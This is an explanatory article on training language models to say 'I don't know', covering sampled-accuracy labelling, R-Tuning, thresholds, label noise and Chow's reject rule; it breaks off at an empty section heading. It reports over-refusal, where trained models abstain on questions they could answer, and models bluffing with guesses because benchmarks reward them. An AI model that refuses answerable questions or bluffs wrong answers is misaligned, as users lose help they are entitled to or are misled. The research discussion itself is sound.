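# Splitting questions into known and unknown by sampled accuracy to train a language model to say "I don't know"

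## How models are trained to say "I don't know"

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. Most models answer factual questions this way whether or not their training supplied the fact, and researchers call the plausible but false answers hallucinations. Abstention training tries to reduce hallucinations by further training the model to reply "I don't know", or something equivalent, to questions it would probably get wrong.

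The developer first has to find out which questions the model can answer. These differ from model to model, and nobody can read a list of stored facts off a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers therefore usually ask the model a large set of questions and grade its answers.

Most of this work uses closed-book question answering, in which the model is given only the question, with no documents or search engine. A wrong answer then suggests that the model failed to store or retrieve something from pretraining, its long first stage of training on a very large body of text. The usual training set is TriviaQA, a 2017 collection of trivia questions with short reference answers, which has more than 80,000 questions in its training part. The official test answers are not public, so researchers commonly test on the validation part. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention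 without Learning to Abstain*, for instance, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and tested on 11,313.

The same model can give different answers to the same question, depending on how the software picks tokens. With greedy decoding, the software picks the most probable token at every step, so repeating the question gives the same answer. With sampling, it draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to one. For example, three candidate tokens with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at temperature 1 have probabilities of about 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05 at temperature 0.7. At temperatures close to zero, sampling almost always picks the same token as greedy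 decoding.

Asking a model the same question several times can reveal that it doesn't know the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

### Why an untreated model guesses

After pretraining, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning. They supply inputs paired with the outputs they want, called targets, and adjust the weights to make the targets more probable. They do this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log P(token | everything before it) over the tokens of the target. Targets to which the model gives low probability add more to the loss and move the weights further than targets it already gives high probability.

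Nothing in this procedure checks whether the model had the fact beforehand. If every target in the training set is an answer, every example pushes the model towards answering, and none makes "I don't know" more likely. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, blamed conventional fine-tuning for hallucination on these grounds: a model that trains only on correct answers learns to guess. (Fine-tuning on facts that are new to the model can also raise its rate of false answers in the end, according to earlier work that Kalai and colleagues cite.)

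Grading also encourages guessing when developers tune models to do well on tests. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a student bluffing through an exam that has no penalty for wrong answers. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

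### The recipe on one question

One question in the R-Tuning experiments is "What field does Lee Alvin DuBridge work in?", and the reference answer is physics. The developer puts the question to the model before any training to abstain. If the model replies "Music", as one conventionally fine-tuned model did, the reply doesn't match the reference, so the developer labels the question unknown and makes "I do not know the answer." the training target. If the model answers a question correctly, such as by saying "Jakarta" when asked where Lion Air has its headquarters, the developer labels the question known and uses the answer as the target. After doing this for several thousand questions, the developer fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way on the mixed set of targets.

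The model should learn to associate abstaining with whatever internal state goes with lacking a fact, rather than just memorize a list of questions to refuse. The test therefore always uses new questions, so it does not ask about DuBridge's profession again.

The labels describe one version of one model, so a developer who switches to a more knowledgeable model has to ask all the questions again. Grading errors also matter more than they would in an ordinary test, because they become wrong training targets. Zhang, Diao and colleagues counted a free-text answer as correct if its first few tokens contained the reference answer, a rule that marks valid synonyms as wrong. Later work often uses a second language model to grade answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared the model that graded their test answers with human graders on 300 outputs and found 91% agreement. In 25 of the 27 disagreements,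 the model had rejected a correct answer. Similar errors during labelling would train a model to abstain on questions it can answer.

### R-Tuning

*R-Tuning*, short for Refusal-Aware Instruction Tuning, was an early version of this recipe. The model answers each training question once, and whether that answer is right decides the label. Unlike in the simple account above, the target in the main version contains the correct answer even when the model answered wrong. After the answer comes a fixed question, "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?", and then "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. For the DuBridge question, the model would therefore train on "Physics", followed by the fixed question and "I am unsure", so it learns the missing fact and a statement of doubt about it in the same example. Given a new question,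 the trained model first answers it and then completes the sentence "I am ...". A user can treat "unsure" as an abstention.

A variant called R-Tuning-R replaces the whole target for each unknown question with one of 16 phrases expressing ignorance, and uses the plain answer for known questions. This variant most resembles later abstention training. Zhang, Diao and colleagues preferred the longer form because replacing answers discards correct ones that could be used for training, and because a model that outputs either an answer or a refusal gives no way to rank its answers by confidence.

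Their experiments used three models that were small even then: OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B (the numbers are billions of weights). The two main datasets were ParaRel, which has questions about simple facts such as a person's citizenship, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. On ParaRel, LLaMA-13B trained with R-Tuning-R answered 44% of the test questions from familiar domains and got 87% of those right. With conventional fine-tuning, the same model answered all of these questions and got 67% right.

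R-Tuning-R looks much better against the original model than against conventional fine-tuning. Per 100 questions, it gave about 38 right answers and 6 wrong ones. The original model, before any fine-tuning, gave about 42 right and 58 wrong, so R-Tuning-R removed most of the errors and lost few correct answers. Conventional fine-tuning gave about 67 right and 33 wrong. Compared with that, R-Tuning-R gave about 28 fewer wrong answers but also about 28 fewer right ones.

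On MMLU, the smallest model answered under 6% of the familiar-domain questions and got 22% of those it answered right, about the same as guessing among four options, so it had learned to abstain but not which questions to abstain on. The 13-billion-parameter model answered 43% and got 57% of those right, compared with 43% for conventional fine-tuning on all questions.

The main version's "sure" and "unsure" also make it possible to rank all answers by the model's confidence and check whether the correct ones come first. Average precision measures the quality of this ranking, and a perfect ranking scores 100. With the 13-billion-parameter model on familiar MMLU subjects, R-Tuning scored 69 and conventional fine-tuning scored 52. On familiar ParaRel domains the two methods were almost level, at 94.4 and 94.0. On unfamiliar ParaRel domains, the 7-billion-parameter model did worse with R-Tuning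 than with conventional fine-tuning (75 against 78).

Zhang, Diao and colleagues also tested models on questions with no answer, such as one asking for the lifespan of an invented animal. Models trained with R-Tuning refused between 87% and 99% of these questions, depending on the model and dataset, while conventionally fine-tuned models refused at most 35%. A model that refused every question would score 100%, so this test can only supplement one that uses questions with answers.

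A third variant, R-Tuning-U, splits the questions without reference answers. The model answers each question ten times at temperature 0.7, and the developer computes the entropy of the answers, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of the ten that give a particular answer. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, an even split between two answers gives 0.69, and ten different answers give 2.30. The half of the training questions with the highest entropy get "I am unsure", and the rest get "I am sure". This variant had higher average precision than the main version in all six comparisons on ParaRel and two of the six on MMLU.

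Splitting questions by entropy has two weaknesses as a test of knowledge. If a model gives the wrong answer "Music" ten times out of ten about DuBridge, the entropy is zero and the question is labeled certain. The split also always labels half of the questions uncertain, so a model that can answer 90% of them is still trained on "unsure" for half.

### From one graded answer to many

Later work builds on a method that combines repeated sampling with grading against a reference. The developer samples, say, ten answers to each question and calculates the share that are correct, called the question's sampled accuracy. A single answer would give an accuracy of either 0 or 1, so the question could be labeled unknown or known directly, but ten answers allow eleven possible values.

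Suppose the model answers the DuBridge question "Physics" six times and "Music" four times. If only one answer were sampled, the question would have a 60% chance of being labelled known and a 40% chance of being labelled unknown. Greedy decoding removes this randomness, but it doesn't show that the model often gives a different answer. Sampling ten answers shows the split, but the method then needs a threshold, the sampled accuracy at or above which a training question counts as known. For these ten answers, a threshold of 0.5 keeps "Physics" as the target, while a threshold of 0.7 changes it to "I don't know".

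A question is known if all the sampled answers are correct, unknown if none are, and partly known if only some are. These definitions do not depend on the threshold, but a binary split has to treat each partly known question as either known or unknown. Sampling several answers per question also takes more computing time, since ten answers to each of 80,000 training questions require 800,000 generations before fine-tuning starts.

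### Counting what training changed

To judge the effect of abstention training, researchers compare the model's answers to the same test questions before and after it. Each answer is right or wrong before training and right, wrong or an abstention afterwards, which gives six possible transitions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues base their analysis on these transitions. The table shows invented counts of each for 100 questions.

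| Before training | Right after | Wrong after | Abstained after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 48 | 2 | 10 | 60 |
| Wrong | 4 | 11 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 52 | 13 | 35 | 100 |

The 10 abstentions in the first row are lost correct answers, and the 25 in the second are avoided errors. The trained model answers 65 of the 100 questions, so its coverage is 65%. Thirteen of those answers are wrong, so its risk is 20%. Before training, coverage was 100% and risk was 40%.

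The number of wrong answers fell from 40 to 13, and 25 of those 27 fewer errors were avoided by abstaining. The other 2 came from changed answers, because the model corrected 4 wrong answers but got 2 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Fine-tuning changes what a model answers as well as whether it answers, so the counts of "lost" and "avoided" answers are approximations. They assume that a model which abstains would otherwise have repeated its old answer, but the fine-tuned model might have answered some of the 25 correctly.

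Two further scores measure each kind of abstention separately. Over-conservativeness, a measure of over-refusal, is the share of questions the model initially answered correctly but now abstains on, here 10 out of 60, or 17%. Prudence is the share of questions the model cannot answer on which it abstains. This is 25 out of 36, or 69%, leaving out the 4 questions the model learned to answer. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models, also includes the 2 answers that fine-tuning spoiled in the denominator, which gives 25 out of 38, or 66%. The difference is small here but can grow if fine-tuning spoils many answers.

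A model that always abstains has perfect prudence and the worst possible over-conservativeness, so neither score means much without the other. Hallucination rate and accuracy can also mislead on their own. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the original model, with its 60 right and 40 wrong answers, answers each question. On average it now gives 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Its hallucination rate, the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, halves from 40% to 20%, but each answer the user receives still has a 40% chance of being wrong, because the coin toss is unrelated to the questions. Accuracy over all questions makes the model look worse instead, falling from 60% to 30%, because it counts every abstention as a mistake.

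Subtracting the hallucination rate from accuracy also gives a score that can improve when a model abstains at random. A weaker model with 30 right and 70 wrong answers scores −40 points. If a coin toss decides whether it answers each question or says "I don't know", its score rises to −20 on average.

Refusing questions at random doesn't raise a model's accuracy on the questions it answers, but answering only the easiest ones does. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second is useful on far more questions, and it might be just as accurate as the first if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about. To tell which model abstains better, we have to compare their risk at the same coverage.

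The original R-Tuning accuracy figures do not meet that standard, because they compare a model that answered 44% of the questions with one that answered all of them. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained the method on newer models and matched the coverage, R-Tuning had a higher average risk than selective answering, in which the model answers every question and a separate confidence score is then used to choose which answers to withhold.

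## What sampled accuracy measures

When a language model answers a question by sampling, each possible answer has some probability of coming out. The probabilities of all the correct answers add up to the chance that a single random answer is right. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, write this chance as an expectation over the model's answers:

p = Σ P(r | q) · C(r)

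Here q is the question, the sum runs over every possible answer r, P(r | q) is the probability that the model gives that answer, and C(r) is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If we ask a model for the capital of France and it says "Paris" with probability 0.5, "the city of Paris" with probability 0.2 and "Lyon" with probability 0.3, then p is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

Nobody can list every answer a model might give to a question, so developers estimate p, the probability that the model answers correctly, by sampling m answers. If k of them are correct, the sampled accuracy is k/m. This share approaches p as m grows, so we can call p the true accuracy, meaning only that it is free of sampling error.

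In *Alignment for Honesty* (2023), Yang, Chern and colleagues drew ten answers to each question at temperature 1 and counted the question as known if at least one answer was correct (a threshold of 0.1). In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024), Cheng, Sun and colleagues also drew ten answers at temperature 1 but counted a question as known only if all ten were correct.

### Two questions with the same accuracy

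Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 0.4 on each of two questions at temperature 1. On the first question, six wrong answers have a probability of 0.1 each, while on the second, a single wrong answer has a probability of 0.6. Assume that every answer is one token long, so that the greedy answer is the most probable one.

| | Scattered errors | Single error |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy at temperature 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
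| Greedy answer | Right | Wrong |
| Share of samples that agree with the greedy answer | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| True accuracy at temperature 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.31 |

Two questions can have the same sampled accuracy even though a user who gets greedy answers would always see the right answer to one and never to the other. This can happen when the model's wrong samples are scattered across many answers for the first question but concentrated on a single answer for the second.

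Greedy and sampled answers can differ greatly in accuracy. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 hard questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each at temperature 1. On average, 21.2% of the greedy answers were right, compared with 13.3% of the sampled answers. The most frequent answer was right for 22.0% of the questions. These figures suggest that a correct leading answer with scattered errors behind it was more common than a single dominant error.

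Labels from sampling can conflict with greedy answers in both directions. Yang and colleagues built their training set from equal numbers of questions that the model's greedy answer got right and wrong, then labelled them by sampled accuracy. They say the model could hardly be expected to know the answers to around 25% of the questions. This suggests that about half of the questions with a wrong greedy answer had at least one correct sample and were labelled known. A question with a correct greedy answer can also be labelled unknown. Yang and colleagues found that Llama-2-Chat-7B answered 69% of TriviaQA test questions correctly with greedy decoding, but when Cheng and colleagues sampled the same model, only 45% passed the all-ten rule. The two groups graded answers differently, which may account for part of the gap. SliCK, which sorts questions into four categories, uses both greedy and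 sampled answers.

Agreement among answers is a different measure from sampled accuracy. Ni and colleagues define it as the share of samples with the same meaning as the greedy answer, so computing it doesn't require a reference answer. In the table, agreement is higher for the question that the model gets wrong. Agreement can still substitute for sampled accuracy on some datasets, but it is nearly useless on others. On TriviaQA, Ni and colleagues found that a randomly chosen correct answer from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had higher agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one about 90% of the time. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a dataset of questions that require combining several facts, the figure was 55%, compared with 50% for chance.

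### Temperature, prompt and grader

Temperature has a large effect, as the bottom row of the table shows. At temperature 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The true accuracy becomes 0.16/0.22, or 0.73, on the question with scattered errors, because squaring shrinks the small probabilities of the wrong answers most. On the question with a single error, it becomes 0.16/0.52, or 0.31. As the temperature nears zero, the two accuracies approach 1 and 0, so sampled accuracy turns into greedy correctness.

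Many developers also use a setting called top-p. With a top-p of 0.9, which Cheng and colleagues used, the software draws only from the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. This can remove a correct answer altogether. If a wrong token has a probability of 0.92 and the right one 0.08, only the wrong one remains, so every sample will be wrong.

The wording of the prompt can have an even larger effect. Yang and colleagues tested a prompt that told the model it was appropriate to say it couldn't answer. Llama-2-Chat-7B's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 69% to 45%, mostly because the model declined questions it had been getting right. Qwen-Chat-7B's accuracy fell from 44% to 1.5% because it failed to return valid replies. These results come from greedy decoding, but a change this large would also show up in sampled answers. The developer should therefore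 sample with the prompt that users will face, or the labels will describe the model's behaviour under a different prompt.

The grading rule determines which answers count as correct, and different rules suit different questions. Cheng and colleagues checked whether the reference answer appeared in the model's reply. They cite earlier tests in which this kind of string matching agreed with human graders about 90% of the time on TriviaQA and just over 80% on Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries. In their evaluations, Yang and colleagues combined string matching with ChatGPT, which extracted a short answer from the reply and then compared it with the reference.

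Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used Gemini-2.5-Pro as the grader and compared it with GPT-5 on 4,160 answers. The two models agreed on 98.2%, although graders that agree can still share mistakes. Calderon and colleagues calculate accuracy without counting answers that are partly right or don't attempt the question. For example, 3 correct answers, 1 incorrect, 2 partly right and 2 that don't attempt the question give an accuracy of 3/4, or 0.75. Dividing by all eight answers would give 0.375, putting the question below a threshold of 0.5 instead of above it.

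Drawing more samples doesn't remove grading errors. If a grader rejects a share b of correct answers and accepts a share a of wrong ones, the sampled accuracy approaches p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a instead of p, the model's true accuracy on the question. Grading errors also tend to repeat within a question. A model that always answers with the same valid synonym can score 0 out of 10 if string matching doesn't recognise it.

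Published work differs widely in these choices. *TruthRL* (2025) draws the most samples, 256 answers to each question, and marks a question unknown only if none is correct. Calderon and colleagues drew the fewest, eight, but they were measuring models' knowledge rather than training them to abstain.

| Work | Answers per question | Temperature | Top-p, if stated | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 10 | 1 | | Known if at least 1 is correct |
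| Cheng and colleagues | 10 | 1 | 0.9 | Known if all 10 are correct |
| *TruthRL* | 256 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Known if at least 1 is correct |
| Calderon and colleagues | 8 | 1 | | More than half of gradable answers correct |
| Ni and colleagues | 20 | 1 | | No threshold; the share is the target |

A rule that counts a question as known if at least one sampled answer is correct becomes more lenient as the number of samples grows. A question with a true accuracy of 0.01 has a 10% chance of at least one correct answer in ten samples, but a 92% chance in 256. Increasing the samples from ten to 256 mostly lowers the threshold from 1/10 to 1/256 instead of measuring the same boundary more precisely.

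Two recent methods apply the same rule during reinforcement learning, which samples answers from the model and makes those with high rewards more likely. *KARL* (2026) uses the answers sampled during training to decide whether a question is within the model's knowledge, so the label can change as the model does. *REIN* (2026) uses a similar approach and describes the boundary between known and unknown questions as relative to the current model, the number of samples and the decoding settings. The model may have stored the relevant fact even if none of its sampled answers are correct.

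### Guesses, false beliefs and faulty references

Even a precise measurement of true accuracy reflects both knowledge and luck. A model that guesses blindly has a true accuracy of 0.25 on a multiple-choice question with four options and 0.5 on a true-or-false question. The latter is the same as the accuracy of a model that recalls an obscure name half the time. Guessing inflates accuracy much less on questions with many plausible answers, and Gekhman and colleagues chose relations such as "record label" partly because they are hard to guess.

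A model can also guess consistently. If it always picks option C when it doesn't know the answer, its sampled accuracy will be 1 when C is correct and 0 otherwise. Calderon and colleagues avoid this by shuffling the options between the eight samples so that the correct answer is in each of the four positions exactly twice. A model that always picks C then scores 2/8, the accuracy expected from chance.

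Sampled accuracy deals more easily with wrong answers that the model gives consistently. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong greedy answer that the model repeats, in the same or different words, in all 15 samples at temperature 0.5. A question with such an error has a sampled accuracy of 0 and is labeled unknown, which it would not be under R-Tuning-U's entropy split. The number of errors that meet this definition depends on the temperature. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1 and the only alternative is the right answer, the chance of 15 identical errors is 21% at that temperature and 83% at temperature 0.5.

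Sampled accuracy gives a score of 0 both to a model that has learned a falsehood and to one that makes up a new wrong answer every time. Yang and colleagues describe an example of the second kind, a question about a conductor who married one of the subjects of the film *Hilary and Jackie*. The reference answer is Daniel Barenboim, but the model's greedy answer was John Gielgud, and its samples included Simon Rattle, Neville Marriner and Colin Davis. "I don't know" describes this model's state better than that of a model that has learned a falsehood, which may have no internal sign of doubt to help it learn when to abstain.

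Yang and colleagues distinguish world knowledge, the facts that people generally accept, from model knowledge, whatever a particular model has learned. If a model was trained on texts which say that Abraham Lincoln was the first US president, the answer "Lincoln" would faithfully reflect its knowledge. But sampled accuracy compares answers with world knowledge, so the question would count as unknown. Yang and colleagues accept this simplification because they expect most wrong answers to general trivia questions to be made up rather than learned. This is plausible for TriviaQA, but less so for questions about popular misconceptions.

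The reference answer can be wrong. One TriviaQA item asks whether Thomas Edison was afraid of the dark, and the reference answer is "True". Yang and colleagues point out that there is no conclusive evidence either way. In one sample, their model said there was no evidence for the claim. That is a better answer than the reference, but a grader that follows the reference would mark it wrong. As with synonyms, taking more samples would only make the developer more confident in the wrong label.

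### Rephrased questions and hidden facts

Each label applies to one wording of a question, but developers often treat it as a label for the fact. Yang and colleagues warn that rephrasing a question can make a model fail where it would otherwise succeed. Calderon and colleagues compared wordings close to the source text with more natural ones in 104 tests across 13 models and found no statistically significant differences. These tests compare success rates over many questions, so some questions could become easier and others harder without changing the overall rate.

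Reversing a question had a clearer effect. A model might correctly say where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the band when asked who played its first gig there. Without thinking (generating intermediate text before answering), GPT-5 could answer 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reversed ones about facts it had stored by Calderon and colleagues' measure. A "known" label based on the direct question would therefore be wrong for some reversed questions.

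To test whether a model has stored a fact, Calderon and colleagues gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact and had it complete the statement or answer a question about it. They chose facts that would be hard to guess from the text. A fact counted as encoded if the model was right more than half the time on either task. It counted as known if the model passed the same threshold on each of four ordinary questions, two direct and two reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts but, without thinking, failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts. With thinking, models designed for it could recall between 40% and 65% of the facts they had encoded but did not know without it.

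Sampled accuracy also depends on whether the model may think before answering. A developer who samples short answers without thinking, then releases a model that thinks, will have labelled as unknown many questions that the released model can answer. For strong models, an unknown label often means only that the model doesn't produce the answer under the sampling conditions, and it may still have learned the fact.

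Smaller models also have facts they rarely produce. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports that Llama-3-8B's top answer was right on only 17.2% of questions from DBpedia, a database of facts taken from Wikipedia, but that its top five candidates included a correct answer on 57.9%. Part of this gap could come from plausible guesses, since five candidates are more likely than one to include a correct answer by chance.

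Gekhman and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether a given answer was correct, and used it to rank the model's own sampled answers together with the reference answer. For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. Yet for 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Under a split by sampled accuracy, this 9% would be labeled unknown at any threshold.

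Labels also depend on the number of samples when the model rarely produces a correct answer. When Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, it gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. (BMW makes an engine called the B58.) If "Volvo" is the only correct answer that appears, ten samples at temperature 1 have an 11% chance of including it, and 256 samples have a 95% chance. The classifier ranked both "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all the wrong candidates.

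Calling such a question unknown is reasonable for abstention training, because the model would almost always tell a user "BMW". But the label teaches the model to abstain when its activations contain evidence of the right answer. A method that helped the model produce that answer would be more useful than one that taught it to say "I don't know".

### How often ten samples give the wrong label

If the samples are independent, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k correct answers out of m is

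P(k) = C(m, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the m answers are correct. Adding P(k) over every k that meets the threshold gives the chance that the question gets the label known.

With ten samples and a threshold of 0.1, a question is labeled unknown only if all ten answers are wrong. A question with a true accuracy of 0.05 is below the threshold, but the chance of ten wrong answers is only 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so it is labeled known 40% of the time. With a threshold of 1.0, a question is labeled known only if all ten answers are right. For a question with a true accuracy of 0.9, the chance of this is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

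| True accuracy | Known at threshold 0.1 | Known at threshold 0.5 | Known at threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 94% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.40 | 99% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 0.60 | over 99.9% | 83% | 0.6% |
| 0.90 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 35% |

A threshold of 1.0 on true accuracy would exclude almost every question, because sampling at temperature 1 nearly always leaves some chance of an error. In practice, the rule requires all ten sampled answers to be correct, and a question needs a true accuracy of about 0.93 to have an even chance of passing. Labels near this point are very noisy. If two questions both have a true accuracy of 0.9, there is a 45% chance that one is given an answer as its training target and the other "I don't know".

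Grading errors add to this noise. Suppose the model never answers a question correctly but the grader mistakenly accepts 2% of its answers, independently of one another. At a threshold of 0.1, the question has an 18% chance of being labeled known.

The 94% in the table is the chance that a blind guesser among four options passes a threshold of 0.1. This helps to explain why the models that Yang and colleagues trained only on TriviaQA rarely abstained on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark also used for R-Tuning. A version trained to state its confidence in words abstained on under 3% of the questions it couldn't answer. Yang and colleagues note that a model can get 25% of multiple-choice questions like these right without knowing anything.

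They then added 284 MMLU questions to the 8,000 from TriviaQA. The version that states its confidence still abstained on only 15% of the questions it couldn't answer. It uses the 0.1 threshold, so if the added questions went through the same procedure, hardly any of those the model guessed blindly would have been given "I don't know" as the target. Another version trains on each of the ten samples separately and replaces every wrong one with an abstention, so about three quarters of the targets for a blindly guessed question would be abstentions. That version abstained on 79% of the questions it couldn't answer, but also on 45% of those it had been able to answer.

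Some of this apparent over-refusal may be the loss of lucky guesses. The original model got 47% of the MMLU questions right. If every question was either known or guessed blindly from the four options, about 30% were known and another 18% were guessed correctly. A model that answered only the known questions would then seem to refuse 37% of the questions it could answer. This estimate is rough, because real models can often rule out an option or two. Still, the threshold for multiple-choice questions should be well above 0.25 so that lucky guesses rarely count as knowledge. At 0.5, blind guessing passes only 8% of the time.

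The other remedy is to draw more samples. The variance of k is mp(1 − p), so the standard deviation of k/m is √(p(1 − p)/m). To label a question reliably, this has to be small compared with the distance between p and the threshold τ. If we require the distance to be z standard deviations and solve for m, we get

m = z² · p(1 − p) / (p − τ)²

The number of samples needed to label a question correctly grows with the inverse square of the distance between its true accuracy and the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and a 5% chance of a wrong label (z = 1.64), a question with a true accuracy of 0.3 needs about 15 samples. At 0.4 it needs about 65, and at 0.45 about 270. For 80,000 training questions, 65 samples each is 5.2 million answers, and 270 each is over 21 million. A developer can avoid most of this sampling by first drawing ten answers to every question, then drawing more only for questions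 whose sampled accuracy is close to the threshold.

Estimating an overall statistic reliably takes far fewer samples per question than labeling each question reliably. Calderon and colleagues chose eight samples per fact because that was enough to keep the share of facts above their threshold of 0.5 stable to within half a percentage point. But a single fact with a true accuracy of 0.4 would still pass that threshold 17% of the time if all eight answers were gradable.

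Training on many questions may also average out some of the noise. Ni and colleagues trained a model to predict its agreement score from over 560,000 questions, using between 2 and 20 samples per question. With more samples, the raw agreement score got better at separating right answers from wrong ones, rising from 68 to 74 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The trained model's predictions barely changed, scoring 71 with both 2 and 20 samples. But that model was trained on the score itself. If a developer first converts sampled accuracy into a binary label, averaging over many questions recovers the chance of passing the threshold, not the true accuracy. With ten samples and a threshold of 0.1, a question with a true accuracy of 0.05 would still have a 40% chance of getting an answer as its target, however many such questions the training set contained.

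## The threshold as a price on wrong answers

Even if a developer knew a question's true accuracy exactly, this wouldn't settle whether the model should answer it. That also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a correct one does. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L points, so that L is the price of an error. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns on average

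p − (1 − p) · L

Abstaining earns nothing, so answering pays when this is above zero. Solving for p gives the lowest accuracy at which the model should answer:

p ≥ L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, for example, the threshold is 3/4. Answering a question with an accuracy of 0.8 then gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, while answering one with an accuracy of 0.7 loses 0.2. At 0.75, answering and abstaining give the same average score.

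Conversely, a threshold t implies a penalty of L = t/(1 − t) for each wrong answer, whether or not the developer had one in mind.

| Threshold | Price of an error, if a correct answer earns 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/9 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 1.0 | No finite price |

The threshold of 0.1 that Yang and colleagues used implies that the penalty for a wrong answer is only a ninth of the reward for a correct one. At 0.5, the two are equal. No finite penalty justifies a threshold of 1.0. For example, a question with an accuracy of 0.999 is still worth answering if the penalty is less than 999 times the reward. Cheng and colleagues describe high thresholds as conservative and low ones as aggressive, but say they chose 1.0 for simplicity.

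Because these groups drew only ten answers per question, the effective prices of their rules are less extreme. Under the rule that all ten answers must be correct, a question has an even chance of passing when its true accuracy is about 0.93, which corresponds to a price of about 14. Under the rule that one correct answer in ten is enough, it has an even chance at an accuracy of 0.07, which corresponds to a price of about 1/14.

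The penalty for a wrong answer also changes how to read the earlier results on multiple-choice questions. A blind guess among four options scores zero on average if the penalty is 1/3 of a point. If the penalty is 1/9, the guess scores 0.25 − 0.75/9, or about 0.17 points, so a model trained with a threshold of 0.1 should guess. A developer who wants the model to abstain on these questions must think a wrong answer deserves a penalty above 1/3.

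### Chow's rule

This reasoning is much older than language models. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, C. K. Chow (1970) derived the best rule for deciding when a pattern recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. For instance, a program that reads printed characters might pass a smudged one to a person.

Chow's rule is usually written in costs rather than points. A correct classification costs 0, an error costs 1, and a rejection costs c, which is between 0 and 1. The program should accept its most probable class if that class has a probability of at least 1 − c, and otherwise reject the input.

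This is the same rule. Subtracting each score in the points system from 1 gives a penalty of 0 for a correct answer, 1 for an abstention and 1 + L for an error. Dividing these penalties by 1 + L gives 1 for an error and 1/(1 + L) for an abstention. Setting c equal to the rescaled abstention penalty gives a threshold of 1 − c = L/(1 + L).

Combes and Ferrie (2015), in *Cost of postselection in decision theory*, applied the rule to quantum experiments in which physicists discard some outcomes. They point out that if discarding has no penalty, discarding everything is as good as any other strategy. A threshold of 1.0 has the same problem because it gives correct answers no value relative to errors, so a model that always abstains does as well as one that answers only what it never gets wrong. When there are two possibilities and the penalty for rejecting is at least half the penalty for an error,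 rejecting never helps, because a random guess is wrong half the time on average. So on true-or-false questions, abstaining can't improve the score if an error loses no more points than a correct answer gains.

Chow's rule doesn't require exact probabilities, only which side of the threshold each one is on. For example, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a rejection cost of 0.2, once a probability is known to be above 0.8, there is no benefit in learning that it is also above 0.96. The best argument for binary labels is that a more detailed label wouldn't change any decision if the threshold never changes and the model can learn the split.

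*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, notes that changing the rejection cost usually means retraining the part of the system that decides what to reject. Similarly, when the penalty for wrong answers changes in abstention training, a developer who has kept the sampled accuracies can relabel the questions at once but still has to fine-tune the model again.

Selective prediction, the study of predictors that may decline to answer, grew out of Chow's work. Zhang, Wang and colleagues divide its methods into those that leave the predictor unchanged and accept only outputs above a confidence threshold, and those that train prediction and rejection together. For language models, the first kind corresponds to selective answering and the second to abstention training.

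### A worked example with 1,000 questions

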